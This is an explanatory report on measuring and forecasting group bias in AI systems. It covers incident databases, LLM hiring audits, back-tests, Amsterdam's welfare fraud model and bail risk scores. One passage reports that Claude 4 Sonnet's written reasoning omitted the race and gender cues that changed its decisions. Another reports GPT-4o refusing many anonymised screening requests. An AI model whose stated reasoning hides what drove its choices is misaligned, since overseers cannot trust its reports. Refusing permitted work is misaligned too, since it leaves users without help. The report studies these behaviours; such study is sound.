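A team looking for precedents can search several public collections. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which is modeled partly on aviation's accident records. Its entries draw on press and academic reports. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, were one incident with 18 reports. McGregor imagined a product manager searching the database for similar failures before writing the requirements for a new product.

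AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a similar scope and also relies on people to review entries. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically, which gives it more entries and more duplicates. It includes hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in the US. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

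None of these counts is a rate. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If the count doubles, any of the three may have changed. In their self-harm example, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that, over the same period, conversations in which users sought help rose from about 4 million to 12 million and harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Even so, the sixfold rise in entries is poor evidence that each conversation became more dangerous.

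There is no public register of how many automated hiring screeners are in use or how many applications they handle, so a team can't turn a count of hiring incidents into the chance that its own screener will do harm. The share of harms that get reported is also unknown, and it is probably lowest for the statistical harms that fairness forecasts are about. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC also describes as sudden. A gap of two percentage points between groups, spread over a year of applications, doesn't fit that definition and may never enter a database unless someone audits the system or sues.

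Official reporting will not fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities don't have to make the reports public.

Basic details in incident records can also be wrong. The AI Incident Database's *St George's Hospital Medical School* page dates the case to 5 March 1998, exactly ten years after Lowry and Macpherson's editorial appeared. Anyone using that date to count incidents by year would put the case in the wrong decade.

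### Ranking precedents with RiskLens

With thousands of incidents on file, a team needs some way to choose which to read. *RiskLens* ranks 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC by their relevance to a new product. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first describes the product and each incident in terms of eight features, such as the type of technology and the area of use. The system then calculates a score for each pairing:

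score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 otherwise, and each β is the weight of that match. The term *s* is the text similarity of the two descriptions, with weight βₜ, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order. Since *b* is the same for every incident, the ranking depends only on the weighted matches and text similarity.

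A match on type of technology has a weight of 1.178, the highest of any feature, and a match on area of use has a weight of 1.058. The researchers fitted these weights to GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six criteria, including coherence and contextual relevance, rather than to data on harms.

The researchers tested the RiskLens ranking against a simpler one based only on text similarity. For 50 products that the system had not been trained on, they compared the two top-five lists position by position, which gave 246 pairs after they excluded identical recommendations. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant and chose the RiskLens one in 212 pairs (86.2%). In a check of 50 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with a human rater 86% of the time, but the rater was one of the paper's authors, and a co-author verified the ratings.

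GPT-4o therefore described the incidents, supplied the ratings for training and judged the result. The 86.2% shows that RiskLens learned to pick incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant. It does not measure forecasting accuracy, because nobody used the system to predict a harm and then checked whether it happened. The researchers also tested RiskLens on products from the following twenty months and got 85.3%, but this too was measured against GPT-4o's judgments.

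The original eight features also leave out how a system failed and which group it harmed. A screener built on a language model would not match the St George's program on type of technology, the most heavily weighted feature, even if both had learned to copy biased selectors. After a study with 21 participants, the researchers added 13 features. A match on the mechanism of failure now adds 0.356 and a match on the vulnerable groups affected adds 0.193, but a match on type of technology still adds 0.791. The expanded version won 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%, but the researchers had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect what participants asked for, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A team could use the ranking to find cases and then do its own re-sorting by mechanism of failure.

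### Famous failures and missing comparisons

Even a well-matched precedent comes from a biased sample, because people mostly study the systems that caused a scandal. Suppose, in another invented example, that 900 of 1,000 selection systems learned from past human decisions, and that 18 of those 900 caused a scandal, as did 2 of the other 100. The scandal rate is 2% in both groups, so knowing whether a system learned from past decisions would not help predict a scandal. But someone who studied only the 20 scandals would find that 18 involved such systems, and might wrongly conclude that learning from past decisions raises the risk. To find features that do predict failure, researchers would also have to examine systems that caused no scandal.

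They could not assume that those systems were harmless, either. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because its discrimination was written into a program, where investigators could find it. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors elsewhere were influenced by surnames, as Franglen's program was.

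Past cases can also mislead forecasters about which groups a system will disadvantage. Tests of some language models on hiring tasks have found that they favor the groups that human selectors disadvantaged, the opposite of what a forecaster who knew only the older cases would expect. Avoiding a known mechanism of discrimination does not guarantee a fair result either. Amsterdam's officials, well aware of the childcare scandal, set out to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. They dropped it after a pilot in which it was still biased, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

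## Testing a system for group differences before release

Past cases can suggest which groups to watch, but a team has to test the system itself to learn the direction and size of a gap. The two main ways to do this before release are a paired audit, like the one Joe Collier ran on a single application at St George's, and a back-test, which runs the system on past records to estimate what it would have decided. The audit isolates the effect of a sign of group membership, while the back-test reflects every difference between real applicants, so they can give different results for the same system.

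### The human baseline

Paired audits of AI systems grew out of field studies of employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé an African-American-sounding or White-sounding name, so the two sets were equally strong on average. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews.

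For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Having a distinctively Black name made an applicant 2.1 percentage points less likely to be contacted. This gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, which suggests that some employers favoured men and others favoured women.

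The human baseline in a forecast therefore depends on the employer. A system with a 2-point gap would change little at an average company in this study, but it would create a gap at a company that had none.

### A paired audit of 14 language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same method to language models:

1. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs.
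2. For each posting, they built four pairs of candidate profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
3. They submitted each profile separately, with a fixed prompt telling the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.
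4. They compared the two answers in each pair.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-coded profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded profile in 443. In the rest, it gave both profiles the same answer. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly produce such a split. It ignores the pairs with matching answers, because they add nothing to the gap. If neither group had an advantage, each of the other 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

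(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, and would almost never produce one as high as 186. Pairs built for the same posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They ran the same audit on 13 newer models, and compared men with women in 48,048 pairs for every model except Grok. In the table, positive gaps favour White-coded or male names and negative gaps favour Black-coded or female names.

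| Model | Only White-coded accepted | Only Black-coded accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
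| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Nine of the newer models significantly favoured Black-coded names, and none significantly favoured White-coded names. Seven of the nine results remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The gaps for the other four newer models were too small to distinguish from zero.

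An older model's bias may not predict even the direction of a newer model's bias. GPT-4o-mini did not lean the same way as GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier model from the same company, on either race or gender. A developer who replaces the model inside a screening tool therefore needs to repeat the test.

The cause of the reversal is less certain. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training of their models first overcorrected a bias learned from text and then moved towards neutrality, but they did not test this. They also had only one model from 2023, so they can't show that models of that age generally favoured White-coded names. Factors other than age also matter, since two Llama models from 2024 had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

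Names can affect a model's answers even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at zero temperature. Submitting identical profiles twice would show how often this happens.

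The size of a gap in percentage points can also be a poor guide to its importance. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. (Gao and colleagues compare it with 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap in that study after adjusting for employer and occupation.) But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of profiles, so its acceptance rates for the two groups were about 92% and 90%, an impact ratio of 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where White names received 50% more callbacks, the ratio was 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

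Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% of profiles, with a gender gap of 5.80 points. This implies acceptance rates of about 27.9% for women and 22.1% for men, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The model had no significant race gap, so a team that tested only for race would have missed the gender gap.

### How prompts and context change the result

A real employer's prompt usually contains more than a job title and a profile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave four open models a simple hiring task with instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps between groups of about 2 points or less. They then kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11,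 in favour of Black candidates.

Other changes made gaps appear and disappear. When the prompt described Meta, three commercial models that answered only yes or no favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, though that test used an older version of one of the models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it.

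Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the details indicating the applicant's race or gender were changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A team that tests a screener with a short, generic prompt could therefore predict almost no gap between groups, and customers could then create a large one by adding their own instructions. The test should use the prompts, company details and cut-offs that customers will use. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

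Remedies also need testing, because they can cause new problems. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, pairing each résumé with 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Instructing the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. However, when a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

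Removing names works less well if the rest of the résumé also reveals group membership. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names, using either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that it was at least partly due to race rather than to other differences between the colleges, such as prestige.

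To reduce gaps between groups, researchers compared a model's average internal activity on texts associated with Black and White people and found the direction along which the two averages differed. They then moved the activity for every new input to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This kept gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

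The form of answer a test asks for affects what it can detect. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for jobs in India, where a surname can indicate caste. Surnames associated with officially protected castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores. But some ways of asking for a decision hardly registered differences in qualifications. When a software engineer's résumé lost three required qualifications, the average score from MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted both versions every time. A yes-or-no audit of that job could find no gap between groups because hardly anything changes the answer.

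Presentation order is another source of error. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés together, Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger one 58% more often if it came second. Auditors who always put group B's résumé first could mistake this effect for discrimination, so they have to show each pair in both orders.

### Why studies disagree

Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women, but in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model was tested in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

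Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it accepted women 1.85 percentage points more often than men, but in the other study, when given the role of an ordinary recruiter, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher than women's.

Part of the explanation is that the studies changed different things. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. Keita and colleagues also changed titles, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, they swapped the descriptions, so that male names, titles and pronouns appeared with the female descriptions and female ones with the male descriptions. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male descriptions raised the estimate by 1.03%, while the male name, title and pronouns lowered it by a statistically insignificant 0.41%. Its apparent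 preference for men therefore came from the descriptions.

For the other three models, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.19% to 1.47%, even when the descriptions stayed the same. The studies also measured different decisions. A model may recommend more women for interview while suggesting lower pay for them, so a company that uses one model for both tasks would need to test both.

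Whether an audit should change the descriptions depends on what it is meant to predict. If men and women describe themselves differently in real applications, an audit that changes only the name will miss some of the gap. An audit that also changes the descriptions needs realistic ones, but Keita and colleagues took many of theirs from lists that a language model wrote and no human raters had checked.

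Faulty analysis can also create an apparent disparity. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each profile six names, covering three racial groups and two genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft, they compared this gap with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

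The highest and lowest of six noisy scores are usually further apart than two noisy scores, even if names have no effect. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.534σ for six scores and 1.128σ for two, a ratio of 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent disparity.

After correcting the method, Morla and colleagues found a consistent difference between groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and White male names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One of the four had an impact ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold, based on acceptance rates of 50.0% and 64.6%. The test used only 24 profiles, each run twice, so those rates correspond to 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48, a difference of seven decisions.

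### Whether general bias benchmarks predict bias in a task

Testing every use of a model is expensive, but early evidence suggested that a standard bias benchmark might not be a reliable substitute. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the tasks that used them.

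In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with newer models. They compared standard tests of gender and occupation stereotypes with tests based on more realistic outputs, such as bedtime stories and language-learning exercises. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than would be expected by chance.

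*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets covering areas such as recruitment, medicine and law, and concluded that bias in one area does not reliably predict bias in another. The results for hiring were more mixed. Across the eight models, fairness in recruitment had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, but only 0.12 with scores on BOLD, which examines the tone of longer texts.

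The correlation between BBQ and recruitment scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it comes from small Llama models that did badly on both tests. The four commercial models ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 on BBQ but only from 0.67 to 0.71 on recruitment, so BBQ would hardly help an employer choose among them. The BBQ score also includes accuracy, so it may partly measure general ability.

Mekky and colleagues also report that weighting the datasets by severity of harm substantially changes the models' ranking. However, the "unweighted" totals in their comparison match the BBQ scores, not the average of the 12 datasets, so it appears to compare BBQ alone with the weighted score for all 12. GPT-4.1 ranks second on BBQ and fifth on the weighted score. A benchmark like BBQ may help rule out poor models, but it can't replace testing a system on the task it will perform.

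### Back-tests and missing outcomes

If a screener never receives names, a paired audit that changes only names will find no gap, even if the screener's results are unequal across groups, but a back-test still can. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, after removing names and other personal details. They counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the models.

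The lowest ratio for GPT-4o was 0.77, from selection rates of 59.3% for Native American candidates and 76.6% for Asian candidates. Its 95% interval ran from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the true ratio could be above or below the four-fifths threshold. The model selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White candidates. In Gao and colleagues' audit, most of the newer models had a gap in the opposite direction.

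These results are compatible because the paired audit gives Black and White candidates identical qualifications, while real candidates differ in education, experience and the jobs they apply for. A back-test estimates how many people in each group a system would select, but it doesn't show why those numbers differ.

Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a hiring software company, and they also tested the company's own model. It was the most accurate, and its lowest racial impact ratio was 0.957. The objection to the 1979 trial at St George's also applies to this accuracy comparison, because candidates counted as successful if an employer had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. Eightfold had trained its model on hiring data, which gave it an advantage at predicting such decisions.

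*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the best-known back-test in lending, compared predictions of default on US mortgages from a traditional statistical model and from machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of the study, these uneven gains increased disparities between racial groups.

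An invented example shows how better prediction can widen a gap between groups. Suppose an old model gives 1,000 Black and 1,000 White borrowers the same 6% risk of default. A more accurate model splits them into a group with a 4% risk and a group with an 8% risk. If 60% of the White borrowers and 40% of the Black borrowers are in the lower-risk group, the average predicted risk falls to 5.6% for White borrowers and rises to 6.4% for Black borrowers. A lender that charges according to risk would now charge Black borrowers more than White borrowers on average.

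Back-tests of default are also limited because lenders learn who defaults only among the people they lent to. Suppose, in another invented example, that a new model would approve 500 applicants from group B. The lender accepted 350 of them in the past, and 4% defaulted. It refused the other 150, so nobody knows how many would have repaid. If 4% of those 150 would have defaulted, the default rate for all 500 would be 4%. If 20% would have, it would be 8.8%.

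Now suppose the model would approve 800 applicants from group A, 775 of whom the lender accepted in the past. With the same two assumptions, their default rate would be between 4% and 4.5%. The estimate for group B is much less certain because the lender refused more of the applicants whom the new model would approve.

A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could reduce this uncertainty by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses. Selection rates are easier to back-test because the model can score everyone who applied, provided the lender kept the records of those it refused. A back-test therefore predicts impact ratios better than it predicts measures that depend on outcomes, such as the false positive rate.

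### How sample size limits a forecast

Suppose the developer of the invented résumé screener runs a paired audit with 1,000 pairs. In 40 pairs, the screener recommends only the applicant without the sign of belonging to group B, and in 20 only the applicant with it. The measured gap is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2 points against group B. With *n* for the number of pairs, the standard error is

√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*} = √[(0.06 − 0.0004) / 1,000] = 0.77 points

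A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 200,000 applications a year, group B could lose from about 1,000 to 7,000 recommendations annually.

The next table shows how the interval changes with the size of the test, assuming the measured gap stays at 2 points and 6% of pairs still receive different answers. The last column is for a back-test that compares separate applicants from the two groups, with selection rates of 50% and 48%.

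| Pairs, or applicants per group | Paired audit: 95% interval (points) | Back-test: 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.8 to 6.8 | −11.9 to 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −2.4 to 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 3.4 |

Making a test 100 times larger narrows the interval only tenfold. Pairing also narrows the interval, because it removes the variation between applicants. The back-test would need more than 8,000 applicants from each group to match the precision of 1,000 pairs.

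The original forecast gave an 80% probability to a gap of 1 to 3 points. The audit with 1,000 pairs gives almost the same range as its 80% interval. But that interval covers only the uncertainty from which pairs happened to be chosen. To use it as the forecast, the developer would have to assume that group B's real résumés are as strong, by the screener's criteria, as everyone else's, and that customers will use the screener exactly as in the test. Karvonen and Marks changed one model's gap by 9 points just by adding details about a company.

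## Why results change between the test and real use

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained or tested on. Few organisations measure group differences both before and after launch, so its effect on fairness is rarely known. Amsterdam did measure both for Smart Check, the welfare fraud model it abandoned in 2023.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

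When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted a model to do this screening. The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

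Amsterdam trained its welfare model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each had a label for whether it had been worth investigating, and the city admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The data also covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

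The city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. This is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should face them at a higher rate than another. The measure is also practical because calculating it only requires checking the people the model flagged, whereas a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong.

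Lighthouse published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, 1.29 times as likely by the city's measure and 1.70 times by the false positive rate. Dutch applicants fared worse by the last measure, because a larger proportion of their flags were wrong.

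The city's first test under realistic conditions used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city found that its caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

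To correct the model, the data team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The team could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and do the reverse for applicants without the label. The model would then learn from data in which half of each group is labelled as worth investigating. Amsterdam adjusted the weights in these directions, for Western and non-Western nationalities only.

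After the reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the proportion of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness for migrant women.

The city then published something close to a forecast. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The city gave no expected gap between groups, range or probability, so only a clear failure could prove its claims wrong.

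The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model between April and August 2023. This time, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also reports that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot.

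By contrast, the city's own evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently. Lighthouse states that the model fully replaced their screening, which left no side-by-side comparison. If so, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers rests on comparing different applicants at different times.

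### Possible reasons for the reversal

The change in the proportion of investigation-worthy cases can explain the extra investigations. A score of 0.56 suggests that a case is more likely than not to be worth investigating, but that is only true if such cases are as common as they were in the training data. Scores can be converted with this formula:

odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of the label in use / odds of the label in training)

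Suppose the label applied to half of the training cases and applies to 7% of new applications. A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. Multiplying by the odds among new applications, 0.07 / 0.93, gives adjusted odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This is a rough guide because 7% is the proportion that caseworkers flagged, which may not be the proportion worth investigating. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy.

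The direction of the bias is harder to explain. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to fairness measures when the proportion of positive cases in each group changes but nothing else does. In their setting, people with a given label in a given group look the same to the model before and after the change. The false positive rate therefore stays the same, as does the proportion of positive cases that the model catches. The proportion of the group that it flags does change:

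share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the proportion of the group who are positive cases, *s* is the proportion of those cases that the model flags, and *f* is the false positive rate. The second part, (1 − *p*) × *f*, is the false positive share. Amsterdam had chosen this measure, which changes whenever *p* changes.

The results for the original model imply that *p* was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If *p* fell to 7% for both groups and the false positive rates stayed at 25.86% and 43.88%, the false positive shares would rise to 24% and 41%. The model would wrongly flag many more applicants in both groups, and the ratio of the non-Dutch share to the Dutch share would rise from 1.29 to 1.70.

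The same reasoning suggests that the reweighted model should also have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in the pilot. Suppose reweighting had made the false positive shares exactly equal in data where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. The false positive rate would then have to be 1.31 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If 93% of each group were not worth investigating, non-Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged 1.31 times as often. The pilot found the opposite, so a change in *p* can't explain the reversal unless the change was very different in the two groups.

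This calculation assumes that error rates stayed the same, which is doubtful. The model had learned to separate the guilty from the innocent among applicants already under suspicion, but the pilot used it on all applicants. Those who had been investigated and cleared probably differ from typical innocent applicants, because something about them had looked suspicious.

The applicants may also have changed between the first test and the pilot, which were more than a year apart. For a fixed model and threshold, a change in the mix of groups alone would not alter any group's false positive share, although *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) treats such a change as the main cause of bias in use. If twice as many Dutch people applied, the model would wrongly flag twice as many of them, but the same proportion. A change within a group could alter that proportion.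 For example, the model used the number of addresses an applicant had on file, so if more of the Dutch applicants had moved often, the group's scores might have risen.

Investigators' judgements are another possible cause. A flag counts as a false positive when an investigator decides that the case was not worth pursuing. If investigators clear women and Dutch nationals more readily than others on the same evidence, those groups will have more recorded false positives whether a model or a caseworker flags them. The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias, though this may be a coincidence. The city could have tested this explanation by having several investigators judge the same files without seeing the applicant's name, gender or nationality.

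Finally, the reversal may be partly due to chance. The 22% difference between men and women can't be tested without knowing how many of each the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The gap would be 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 5.3, so there might be no real difference. If wrong flags were twice as common, at 160 men and 195 women, the gap would be 4.4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.4, which excludes zero. A less even split, which is likely for nationality, would widen the interval. Lighthouse also compared results for eight demographic characteristics, which makes it more likely that some would show a gap by chance.

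The reversal has therefore been reported but not established, and the city's evaluation may have been inconclusive because the pilot was too small. The pilot still counted against the forecast, since the city could not confirm that the model treated groups more equally. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. A longer trial would have reduced the role of chance, but more people would have faced investigation before the city knew whether the model was fairer.

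### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Smart Check's flags led directly to a human check, but in many systems a person decides whether to act on the output. A back-test that ignores this decision predicts the system's output rather than the action taken. Some of the best evidence of this comes from US courts.

Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant, sometimes on condition of paying bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They faced the missing-outcome problem that lenders have, since nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To get around it, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they receive similar cases:

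1. They took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known.
2. They used the model to pick out the riskiest of these and counted them as jailed, until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges.
3. They compared the outcomes of the remaining defendants with those of the people the stricter judges had released.

In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. However, all the simulations assumed that the model's predictions determined who went to jail.

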